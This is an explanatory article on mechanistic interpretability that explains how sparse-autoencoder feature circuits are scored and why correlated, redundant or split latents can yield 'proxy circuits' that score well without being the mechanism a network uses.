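# Proxy circuits: how to tell a meaningful feature circuit from one that only scores well

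## Feature circuits, their scores, and what makes one a proxy

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. One of its main products is the feature circuit, a small group of internal features and the connections between them that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour, such as putting a plural verb after a plural subject. A network has too many candidate features to inspect them all by hand, so researchers select and rank candidates by numerical scores. A proxy circuit is a group that scores well even though its members do not play the role researchers attribute to them.

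### From activations to latents

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The numbers at a given point in the network, on a given input, are the activations there. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their output back into it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, the residual stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the input token's vector and the outputs of all earlier components, so it makes sense to talk about what a single component contributed.

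A single neuron, which is one coordinate of an activation vector, seldom works as a unit of explanation because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, attribute this to pressure on models to represent many more concepts than they have neurons. The superposition hypothesis is the geometric version of this idea. A space of d dimensions can hold far more than d features if each feature has its own direction and the directions are only nearly at right angles. The hypothesis remains unproven, and Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Whatever the cause, a label that fits a neuron on some inputs will usually be wrong on others.

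A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard remedy. It is a second, smaller piece of machinery that researchers train on the activations of the first network, and it rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the decomposition as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length one. The number fᵢ(x) is the strength of that direction on this input, b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the sum fails to reproduce. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the fᵢ, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. Marks and colleagues gave their autoencoders 64 times as many directions as x has coordinates, and only a few are active on any one input.

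One such unit, a direction with its strength, is a latent. A latent is an estimate of a feature, and the word "feature" here means a property of the input or of the computation that the network really represents. The estimate can be poor. Nothing in the training objective refers to meaning, or to what later layers do with x; the objective favours any short sum that comes close to x. (A transcoder, a close relative of the SAE, predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the vector it received. Its latents serve the same purpose.)

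Researchers label the latents afterwards. They run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which a latent is most active, and look at which output tokens the latent makes more or less likely. They then write a short description or have a language model write one. According to Hanna and colleagues, how best to evaluate these descriptions is still an open question.

The error term can also be large. In Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, Marks and colleagues found that it accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used publicly released autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and measured unexplained variance of 6% at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. A circuit built from latents alone cannot show any part of the mechanism that is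 in the error term.

### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

A graph can represent a network's computation, with components as nodes and information flow between them as arrows. A circuit is a subset of that graph proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. In a feature circuit, the nodes are latents.

Marks and colleagues start from pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measure the behaviour with a metric m, the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". A latent's indirect effect is the change in m when the model runs on "The teacher" with that latent set to the value it had on "The teachers". Measuring this directly would take one run per latent, so they use gradients to estimate all the effects together. The exact form of the approximation influences which latents rank highest. They average over many pairs, keep the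 latents whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold in either direction, and then select connections the same way. They also include the SAE errors as nodes in the graph, so that computation the latents fail to capture is not attributed to them.

Marks and colleagues applied this to four kinds of sentence in Pythia-70M. One of the harder kinds is "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with the nearer "managers". For this construction they set a high threshold to get a circuit small enough for a person to annotate, which left 86 nodes. They interpret the circuit as having two paths. On the first, some latents respond to the number of the main subject, and later latents promote matching verb forms. On the second, latents that respond to the boundaries of relative clauses and prepositional phrases help carry the number information to the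 end of the clause, just before the verb. Much of the same circuit appeared for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", which suggests that the model handles the two constructions in mostly the same way.

Marks and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate how interpretable various units were. The crowdworkers rated latents significantly more interpretable than neurons, and latents from the circuits more interpretable than randomly chosen latents. These ratings measure how easily people can interpret a latent, but not whether their interpretation is correct.

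### Ablation and the scores built on it

Researchers test a circuit by ablating parts of the network and observing the output. Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that does not depend on the current input. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset, and Marks and colleagues take a separate average for each token position. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another input, for instance on the plural sentence when the model is processing the singular one.

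Mean ablation keeps whatever all the inputs have in common (that a subject has gone by and a verb is coming) and removes only what distinguishes one input from another, while zero ablation removes both. Li and Subramani ran their experiments with each. The resulting drops in accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, and of 0.86 and 0.80 for circuits of single neurons, depending on which of two selection methods they used. Their general conclusions held under both kinds of ablation, but individual figures changed more. For example, the average importance score of one set of neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-3B Instruct was 0.49 under zero ablation and 0.36 under mean ablation.

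The most common score is faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit preserves the output when researchers ablate everything else. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit and ∅ for the empty circuit, in which nothing escapes ablation. Let m(C) be the average of the metric when only C is left running. Then

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the intact model averages 3.0 on the metric, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit alone 2.5. Faithfulness is then (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5), or 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the distance between a model with no information about the particular input and the intact one. Subtracting the ablated model's score ensures that an empty circuit scores 0. Barez and colleagues define a related sufficiency score as the plain ratio m(C) / m(M), which would give an empty circuit 0.17 on these invented numbers.

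Faithfulness scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A value above 1 means that the circuit outscores the full model, and a negative value means that it does worse than the fully ablated one, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains. Of 59 circuits which that study found with one popular selection method and then scored on the same kind of data, 17 fell below 0.3, including four at or below zero. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) counts a circuit as faithful from 85% upwards, a cutoff set by convention, and reports values over 100% unchanged. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) instead defines faithfulness as the divergence between the output probabilities of the full model and those of the circuit, so zero is the perfect score. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires checking the definitions first.

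On the normalised measure, Marks and colleagues found that feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the performance on subject-verb agreement, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half. Part of this large gap comes from the counting, because an error node counts as one node even though it is a whole vector of unexplained activation. Marks and colleagues concede that an error node cannot be compared fairly with a neuron. When they removed the error nodes of the residual stream, performance collapsed. They also scored the circuits only from layer 2 onwards, because the earliest layers process specific words that may not appear in the test data.

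The 86-node circuit, which gives a readable account of how the model gets past the relative clause, has a faithfulness of 0.21. This means it recovers about a fifth of the gap between the ablated model and the intact one. The low score is evidence that the account is incomplete, but not that it is wrong, so it doesn't make the circuit a proxy.

Necessity turns the experiment round: ablate the circuit and leave everything else running. Write M∖C for the model without the circuit.

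necessity(C) = (m(M) − m(M∖C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

This equals one minus the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, if the same form of ablation is used throughout. Marks and colleagues report that faithfulness, which they call completeness and which should ideally be 0. Their feature circuits did well on this measure. Ablating only a few nodes eliminated the model's performance, while the same damage took hundreds of neurons.

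A circuit can be faithful without being necessary. If ablating the circuit in the invented example lowers the metric only from 3.0 to 2.6, its necessity is 0.4 / 2.5, or 0.16, while its faithfulness is 0.8. Both figures can be right because other parts of the network may be able to do the same work, which researchers call redundancy. Barez and colleagues judge redundancy to be common enough that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

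Minimality measures how small the circuit is, usually as a share of all the nodes or connections in the graph. A small circuit is easier to read, but its size depends on which unit is counted. In Li and Subramani's Gemma-2-2B experiments, circuits made of latents averaged 226 units and circuits made of neurons averaged 2,242, at similar necessity. The 226 latents were about 0.05% of a pool of 425,984, which contains a great many other groups of the same size.

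### Three claims behind one score

A reader who sees a labelled feature circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 in a paper is likely to believe three things about it. The first is that the group of latents predicts the behaviour, so most of the model's output can be recovered from these latents alone. The second is that the intact network uses the group, so with nothing ablated, the output depends on these latents in the way the diagram shows. The third is that the group means what its label says, so a latent labelled "plural subject" tracks plural subjects and not, for instance, words that end in "s".

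Faithfulness measures how well a circuit predicts the model's behavior. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the circuit, because it is measured on an altered network. It doesn't show whether the features' labels are correct. Shuffling the labels on all 86 nodes of the agreement circuit would leave its score at 0.21, because the calculation doesn't use them. Barez and colleagues warn of much the same gaps when they distinguish a circuit that suffices on the test examples from a complete one, and a feature with a coherent interpretation from one the model causally relies on.

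Li and Subramani found a set of high-scoring latents that a model seems not to rely on for its task. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". For each prompt, they took the tenth of the latents with the highest attribution scores (estimates of how much each latent contributes to the output). They kept the 256 latents that made the list on at least half of the prompts, a natural candidate for the circuit behind the task. Ablating all 256 left the model's accuracy at 1.00. Ablating each prompt's own top tenth cut the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, which made the name more than 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the template of the prompt, while the latents that pick out the name change from one prompt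 to the next.

Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not quite prove it. Accuracy measures only whether the model still ranks the right name first, so it would not reveal a shrinking margin. Each prompt's own group was also several times larger than 256, and larger groups do more damage. Still, the model finds the name without these latents, which removes the main support for a label like "identifies the indirect object".

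A model can rely on a feature circuit that doesn't represent what its label says. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The circuit behind its accuracy contained 67 latents. After inspecting them, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. The classifier did rely on these latents, but nothing in the training data would have contradicted the label "recognises the profession" for the whole group, because gender and profession coincided in every example. On a balanced set, ablating the 55 latents raised accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered the rate at which the classifier's answers matched gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

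A proxy circuit is a circuit that passes a numerical test even though the claim of use or the claim of meaning is false. "Proxy circuit" is a working term, and researchers study parts of the phenomenon under other names. Barez and colleagues describe a "proxy fidelity problem", in which a stand-in model such as an SAE may reproduce a network's outputs through features and circuits the network does not have. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines circuit non-uniqueness, where two different circuits both preserve a model's performance on a task. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) treats unreal latents as false discoveries, the statistical term for findings that are only noise.

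Proxy circuits come in four kinds. Some have activity that correlates with the behaviour, but the network's output does not depend on them. Some are arbitrary picks among duplicates, where several groups of latents share the work or could each do it, but the explanation includes only one. Some reproduce the behaviour only under ablation, when everything around them is frozen, while the intact network computes its answer in another way. The rest score well on the sample by chance, because a search through hundreds of thousands of latents was bound to find some group that did.

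## How correlated noise and redundant features raise a score

All the latents of a sparse autoencoder are computed from the same activation vector, so many of them rise and fall together. A group of latents can predict a property very well by combining weak copies of it, even if the network gets that property from somewhere else. Correlation also produces near-duplicates, and a method that returns a short list often chooses between them based on slight differences in the data.

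### Ten weak latents against the real one

Suppose that a network's choice of verb depends on a quantity s, the strength of the evidence that the subject is plural, and choose units in which s has a variance of 1. The network picks up s through a single latent, r, which equals s plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. A researcher who does not know this looks for latents that predict s. She scores each group by R², the share of the variance in s that the best weighted sum of its members accounts for. If that weighted sum amounts to s plus unrelated noise of variance v, then

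R² = 1 / (1 + v)

so r scores 1/1.25, or 0.80.

The dictionary also contains ten latents that the network does not use for this purpose. Each equals s plus noise of variance 1, so each scores 0.50 on its own, well below r. But if their noise is independent, averaging all ten preserves s and cuts the noise variance to a tenth. The average then scores 1/1.1, or 0.91, which is higher than the score of r, the latent the network uses. Four such latents would tie with r, and five would beat it. The unused group would score higher even with unlimited data, so the result is not due to a small sample.

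Independent noise is an optimistic assumption for latents that read the same vector. An unusually long sentence might push all ten up at once. Suppose that half of each latent's noise variance comes from a common disturbance c and the other half is its own. Averaging shrinks only the second half. If n latents share a fraction q of their noise, the average has a noise variance of

v = q + (1 − q)/n

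which here is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, for an R² of 0.65. Adding more latents of this kind would never lift the score above 1/1.5, or 0.67. A group of ten outscores r only if its members share less than a sixth of their noise.

Shared noise no longer limits the score if the dictionary has a latent that tracks that noise. Let z be a latent equal to c. It carries no information about s, so its own R² is 0. Subtracting it from the average of the ten removes the shared noise, which leaves a noise variance of 0.05 and a score of 1/1.05, or about 0.95. Statisticians call z a suppressor, a variable unrelated to the target that improves a prediction by cancelling noise in other variables.

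| Group | Noise variance left | R² |
|---|---|---|
| The latent the network uses (r) | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| One of the ten others | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| All ten, independent noise | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| All ten, half the noise shared | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| The same ten, with the suppressor z | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same ten, with z and r | 0.042 | 0.96 |

In the last row, adding r, the one latent the network uses, to the ten latents and the suppressor raises the score by less than 0.01. Many stopping rules would reject so small a gain, so the search may never add r. A search that starts from nothing and always adds the most helpful latent would pick r first, because r has the highest score on its own. But it would then add one of the ten (0.83) and the suppressor (0.86), neither of which the network uses.

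A suppressor helps more when it carries little noise besides the disturbance. If z also carried private noise with a variance of 0.5, the best correction would leave the group with a noise variance of 0.30 and a score of 0.77, just below r. A dictionary with hundreds of thousands of latents is more likely to contain a suppressor with little private noise than a dictionary with a few hundred.

The example also depends on the prediction target. The researcher scored her groups by how well they predict s, a property of the input. If she had scored them by how well they predict the network's own output, and that output copied r, then r would have scored 1 and the ten latents with the suppressor would have scored 0.76. Using the output as the target would therefore have ranked r first, but only if the dictionary contained r, which is not guaranteed.

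Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe a real case of missing latents. They studied GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task from the previous section. One attention head that helps copy the right name to the output receives information about both names, and removing either piece changes the model's preference for the right name by a similar amount. SAEs trained on activations from this task consistently found latents for the right name but few for the repeated name. The vectors for the right name are slightly longer, and when the researchers artificially shortened them, the SAEs found more latents for the repeated name. A circuit search that used the original dictionary would have had to rely on other latents that correlated with the repeated name.

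### Weights do not show where the signal is

Ranking a fitted model's inputs by their weights can be misleading. In the example, the best prediction of s gives each of the ten latents a weight of about 0.095 and the suppressor z a weight of −0.95. Part of that tenfold difference in size arises because z has a smaller spread than the latents, but after correcting for spread its weight is still five times theirs. If the researcher ranked the inputs by the size of their weights, she would put z first, even though it is the only one that carries no information about s by itself.

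Neuroscientists had the same problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and took the weights to show where in the brain the signal was. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) begins with an example of two measurement channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the distractor. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so the weights are 1 and −1. They are equal in size although only the first channel contains the signal. The two nonzero weights establish only that at least one of the channels contains it.

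Haufe and colleagues show that a suppressor can have a large positive weight, so checking for negative weights can miss it. In their second example, two experimental conditions differ in the average value of channel 1 but not in channel 2. In their simulated data, channel 1 had a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and channel 2 a correlation of 0.04, while the best combination of the two reached 0.92. That combination gives channel 2 a positive weight twice as large as channel 1's. The noise in the two channels tends to move in opposite directions, so adding channel 2 cancels part of the noise in channel 1.

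They attribute the problem to the direction of the model. A forward model expresses each measurement as a function of the underlying signals plus noise, and its coefficients show how strongly each channel reflects a signal. A backward model, such as a classifier, expresses the signal as a function of the measurements, and its coefficients show how to extract the signal, including how to cancel everything else. A linear backward model can be converted into a forward one. With a single signal, this amounts to replacing each channel's weight with the covariance between that channel and the model's prediction. In their second example, the conversion correctly gives channel 2 a value of zero.

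The conversion again works as intended for the ten latents and the suppressor. The covariance with the group's noisy estimate of s is 0 for the suppressor and 1.05 for each of the ten. But it is 1.00 for r, the real latent, so r does not stand out from the ten, which the network doesn't read. The correction shows which latents carry the signal, but r and the ten all do, so it cannot show which of them the network reads.

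Including a suppressor in a circuit is not always a mistake. In the example, the researcher's regression does the subtraction, but a network could have learned to do the same subtraction in its own weights, and then z would belong in the circuit. Labeling z a detector of plural subjects would still be wrong, because it removes a disturbance from the latents that detect them.

### Sparse selection among near-duplicates

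Researchers prefer small circuits, and limiting a circuit's size partly protects against pooling. A method allowed only one latent would choose r, at 0.80, over any of the ten at 0.50. This protection disappears when r has a near-duplicate.

The lasso is the standard way to fit a linear model with few inputs. It chooses weights that minimise

½ × (mean squared error) + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

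where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that two of the inputs are exact copies. The prediction then depends only on the sum of their two weights, and so does the penalty, as long as neither weight is negative. Nothing in the formula favours one split over another, including the split that gives everything to one copy.

When two latents are nearly identical, a tiny difference in their correlations with the target can determine which one gets a nonzero weight. Suppose the latents and the target are all scaled to a variance of 1. The latents have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, and correlations of 0.71 and 0.70 with the target. At λ = 0.30, the first gets a weight of 0.71 − 0.30 = 0.41. The second latent's covariance with the unexplained part of the target is then 0.70 − 0.98 × 0.41, or about 0.298. That is below the 0.30 threshold for a nonzero weight, so the second latent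 gets zero. The same happens for every λ between 0.21 and 0.71.

The deciding gap of 0.01 is well within sampling error, since the difference between two such correlations has a standard error of about 0.014 on a hundred prompts. A fresh hundred prompts would put the second latent ahead about one time in four. The new circuit would then contain the second latent instead of the first, with almost no change in its score. Zou and Hastie pointed out in 2005 that the lasso tends to keep one variable from a highly correlated group, and not necessarily the right one. Their variant, the elastic net, adds a penalty on the squared weights. Two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 1, so near-copies tend to enter together with similar weights.

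This affects how readers interpret the circuit as well as how stable it is. In a set of sentences with regular nouns, a latent for plural subjects and a latent for words ending in "s" could easily have a correlation of 0.98. Only one of them would appear in the circuit, and readers who saw its label wouldn't know that the other had scored almost as well. Sentences with "children" or "mice" would have distinguished the two, because those plurals don't end in "s".

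Some circuit methods are more vulnerable to this than others. The procedure of Marks and colleagues keeps every latent whose estimated effect passes a threshold, so it keeps both of two near-copies with similar effects. Methods that directly favor small circuits are more vulnerable, whether they use a penalty like the lasso's or delete latents one at a time until the output changes.

### A spare copy inside the network

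The duplicates so far have been in the data, and the network read only one of them. A network can also contain two latents with the same function. Suppose the output is max(a, a′), the larger of two latents that are always equal. Zeroing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, because the other still supplies the same value. The output changes only when both are zeroed.

Taking the maximum is one of several ways later layers might combine two equal latents. The table uses zero ablation, a value of 2 for both latents, and the output itself as the metric.

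| Output | Intact | Without a | Without both | Faithfulness of {a} | Necessity of {a} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of a and a′ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of a and a′ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum of a and a′ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the circuit {a} is perfectly faithful but entirely unnecessary. The circuit {a′} has the same two scores, and choosing between tied circuits is a separate problem. The pair {a, a′} scores 1 on both measures and is the only one of the three that includes the whole mechanism.

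Two common search procedures mishandle a redundant pair. A search that ablates each latent separately and keeps those with an effect will discard both a and a′, because ablating either one alone has no effect. It may then include weaker latents that have no backup. A search that deletes latents one at a time, and stops when the output changes, will delete whichever copy it reaches first and keep the other, so the search order determines which copy appears in the diagram.

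The table also shows that a single latent's scores cannot reveal correlation. All three rows contain the same two perfectly correlated latents, but the results differ because the later layers use them differently. Two latents with identical activity may be interchangeable, each contribute half, or both be necessary.

### How redundant real dictionaries are

The largest survey of duplication is *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), which covers more than 600 SAEs from seven collections, most of them for models with between 70 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions (the directions they add to the reconstruction) had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. This is a loose standard for a duplicate. As a check, they had a language model describe the latents and compared the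 descriptions. Across about 95,000 pairs, latents with closer decoder directions tended to have more similar descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.42, so decoder similarity gives some information about whether two latents have similar meanings, but it is far from a substitute for comparing the meanings themselves.

They then ranked the latents in each SAE by dominance, the average share of the total activation that a latent accounts for. In the median SAE, a latent from the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.74). The ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of the SAEs, and in the rest the pattern was absent or reversed.

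Redundancy was nevertheless rare overall. Depending on the SAE design, only 0.19% to 3.81% of the latents in the most dominant quarter had a redundant partner there, but 21% to 40% of an SAE's ten most dominant latents had one. In the extreme case, an SAE with 65,536 latents for a one-layer model that writes children's stories contained 1.3 million redundant pairs. Very active latents have more opportunity to affect the output, so a circuit is more likely to include redundant latents than the percentages for the whole quarter suggest.

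Training does little to prevent this kind of duplication. If two latents had the same encoder direction, they would always fire together, and the SAE could reduce its sparsity penalty by merging them. Two latents that share a decoder direction but fire on different inputs do not add to the penalty in this way. Zhang and Wang call the result feature sharding and give an example from an SAE for Pythia-160M. One latent fires on definite articles such as "the", the other on possessives such as "whose". On the same text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but together only seven times. Yet their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the network where neither had fired had nearly the same effect. Across 18 prompts, they raised the score of a chosen output token by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, and the overall changes they produced had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

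These two latents seldom fire together, so neither would cover for the other if a researcher ablated it. But they could make a circuit's label too narrow. A circuit found on sentences full of "the" would contain the first latent and miss the second, so its label would tie a general effect to definite articles. Of all the pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions, as these two do. In another 15.3%, one latent fired almost only where the other did.

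Makelov and colleagues found much more extreme splitting when they looked at how their SAEs represented which of the two names in a prompt comes first. Two latents would have been enough, but the SAEs used ten or more, each active on a small, mostly separate subset of the prompts with no clear meaning. SAEs trained with different random seeds, or on different data, produced similar splits more often than expected by chance, so overfitting does not fully explain the result. The researchers also built an artificial dataset of two round clusters, where the ideal SAE has one latent per cluster. A suitably randomised SAE with enough latents reached a lower training loss than the ideal one, whatever the strength of the sparsity penalty and even with unlimited data. The language model evidence covers one task in one small model, and the SAEs were not tuned exhaustively, but the artificial case shows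 that the training objective itself can favour this kind of splitting.

When a property is split across several latents, each one can score low. Suppose that half of all prompts have the property and each of ten latents fires on a different tenth of those prompts. Each latent then fires on 5% of all prompts and has an R² of only 0.05 with the property, although the ten together determine it exactly. A latent with an R² of 0.50 would outrank all ten, even if the network didn't use it.

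An example from a very small language model shows how much a circuit can shrink when correlated latents no longer count separately. The model has four layers and 216,000 parameters, and was trained to predict the works of Shakespeare one character at a time. To find its circuits, researchers deleted latents layer by layer for as long as the output stayed close to the original. With zero ablation, one circuit needed 59 latents. They then replaced the deleted latents with values from other inputs on which the remaining latents had similar activity. This cut the circuit to 20 latents, with nearly the same error (0.20 per layer instead of 0.18). So most of the 59 latents had values that could be predicted from the rest, at least well enough for this output. The model may still use those latents, because the replacement gave them plausible values instead of removing them.

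Only joint ablation tests whether the latents in a network have overlapping effects. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, did this in Geneformer, a transformer that processes the gene activity of single cells instead of text. He chose eight sets of three latents. In seven of the sets, the labels all came from one biological process, such as cell division. For each set, he ablated every combination of its latents in 200 cells and measured the effects on latents in a later layer. The relevant ratio is the effect of ablating the latents together divided by the sum of their separate effects. It equals 1 if the effects add up.

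An earlier study of 20 pairs of related latents put the ratio of their combined effect to the sum of their separate effects at 0.74. For the seven related triplets, the ratio averaged 0.59. If each latent has an effect of 1 on its own, two together have an effect of 1.48 and three have 1.77, so the second adds 0.48 and the third only 0.29. Of the 5,000 effects examined, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of their parts, and only seven were larger.

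Kendiukhov takes this as proof of massive redundancy, with each latent carrying a copy of the same information. The ratios show that the effects overlap, which does not establish that one latent can replace another. In the table of three outputs above, the maximum is the case with a true spare copy. Ablating either latent alone has no effect and ablating both has a large one, so the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. The minimum, where the network needs both latents, gives a ratio of 0.5. The ratios of 0.74 and 0.59 are below 1, like the minimum's, and he found almost no joint effects larger than the sum, which is evidence against pure spare copies among the latents he tested. A simpler explanation may be that a later latent cannot fall below zero, so once the first ablation has reduced it nearly to zero, the second has little left to remove.

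The eighth triplet combined latents from two different processes, DNA repair and cell division. If the low ratios came from latents of one process sharing information, this triplet's ratio should have been closer to 1. It was 0.56, slightly lower than the average for the related triplets. A single triplet cannot settle the question, but this result also suggests that much of the overlap comes from how the later layers respond to any ablation, whatever the ablated latents represent.

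## Choosing the score that selects features

Joint ablation can show whether latents overlap, but a dictionary of 425,984 latents contains about 91 billion pairs. Researchers therefore start by scoring latents one at a time and keeping the highest-scoring ones. An observational score measures how a latent's activity varies with the behaviour on ordinary prompts. A gradient score estimates how the output would respond if the latent changed. An ablation score measures the response directly by ablating the latent and running the network again. The compute required usually rises in that order, and different proxies score well on each type.

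### Scores from watching the network

The simplest approach is to record each latent's activity while the network runs on many prompts. A researcher can then correlate that activity with the behaviour, compare its average on two classes of prompt, or apply a rank test, which checks whether values from one class tend to exceed values from the other. She can also train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property from the activations, and rank latents by their weights in the probe. One forward pass per prompt gives the activity of every latent, and the same records can be reused for any number of behaviours.

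All these scores estimate association, so they also select latents whose activity correlates with the behaviour even though the output does not depend on them, like the ten unused latents in the earlier example.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why a more sophisticated statistic would not solve this in general. Suppose two latents, a and a′, have equal values on every prompt. One network outputs a, and another outputs a′. The two networks give the same output on every prompt, so any correlation, rank test or probe weight is the same for both. But zeroing a sets the first network's output to zero and leaves the second network's output unchanged.

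The general proof has the same structure. Natural prompts move the activation vector in only some directions. We can add a linear term to the function that maps activations to outputs, choosing one that is constant along those directions and has an arbitrary slope along the rest. The new function can match the old one on every natural prompt, but an intervention that pushes the activation in one of the other directions can now have a first-order effect of any size and either sign.

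A researcher with access to the weights has one particular network, so these alternatives are hypothetical for her, and Guo and colleagues agree that gradients supply the missing information. The proof limits only what activity records can establish by themselves, and this limit matters less when the prompts cover more directions. The tests grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most eleven in a group, and eleven points span at most ten directions in a space with thousands. At the median, nearly all of a steering edit (adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the activation) lay outside that span, though larger groups would cover more directions.

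They also break down the error that results from using a probe as a forecast. Fit a straight line from a latent's activity to the output, and the line implies that removing the latent will change the output by a certain amount. Then

probe-implied change − gradient estimate = curvature + omitted variables − covariance

The curvature term arises when the output is nonlinear in the latent, so that the slope across prompts differs from the average of the slopes at individual prompts. The omitted-variable term covers anything that varies with the latent across natural prompts but doesn't change when a researcher edits only the latent. If the output equals a′ and the researcher fits a line to a, this term is the entire error, because the line has a slope of 1 but changing a has no effect. The covariance term appears when a latent tends to fire most strongly on prompts where the output is unusually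 sensitive or insensitive to it.

Guo and colleagues measured the error on eleven tasks in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Where ablating a single latent changed the output at all, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while the probe-implied change had the right sign in 17 to 35%. A prediction of zero counted as a wrong sign, so the probe's figures can't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip. The probe used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for any latent that fires only on earlier tokens. For latents chosen for their large probe weights, the size was also wrong, with the weight typically more than 100 times the measured response to a small steering edit.

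In one example, chosen after seeing the results, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an observational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403.

*Probes and the latents behind them.* A probe can be accurate while most of its weight is on latents that have little influence on the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to factual statements that the model was instructed to judge deceptively. They ranked SAE latents by how closely their directions aligned with the probe's weights, and again by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, which is far more than the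 0.6 expected by chance but a small part of either list.

They then found that ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it on 27%. Ablating latents that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%. However, ablating the probe-only latents shifted the probe's output almost five times as far as ablating the shared ones. On statements not used for the ranking, ablating the shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers and ablating the probe-only latents flipped 8.5%, a smaller gap than before.

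Part of the gap arises because the alignment ranking ignores how active a latent is, and ablating a latent that rarely fires has little effect. Tiwari and colleagues also chose 16 latents by how much they contributed to the probe's reading, a score that accounts for activity. Ablating these flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 13% for the same number of shared latents. The selection used no gradients of the model's output, so a good observational score can find influential latents. It helped that this probe's direction already had a causal effect on the answers, which many probes lack.

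Sparse probes, like the lasso, choose almost arbitrarily among correlated inputs. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim by Gao and colleagues that a few neurons detect and influence a language model's false answers. In Gemma 3 4B, a sparse probe selected four to ten of 348,160 neurons for each set of questions. It separated false answers from correct ones very well on biomedical questions (an AUROC of 0.974, where 0.5 is chance) but poorly on open-domain web questions (0.628).

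Of the 22 neurons the probe selected across three question sets, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with a neuron it left out. Refitting the probe on resampled data changed the selection. On average, two fits shared 45 to 69% of the neurons that either one selected, depending on the question set. When the researchers penalised squared weights instead, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked near the top.

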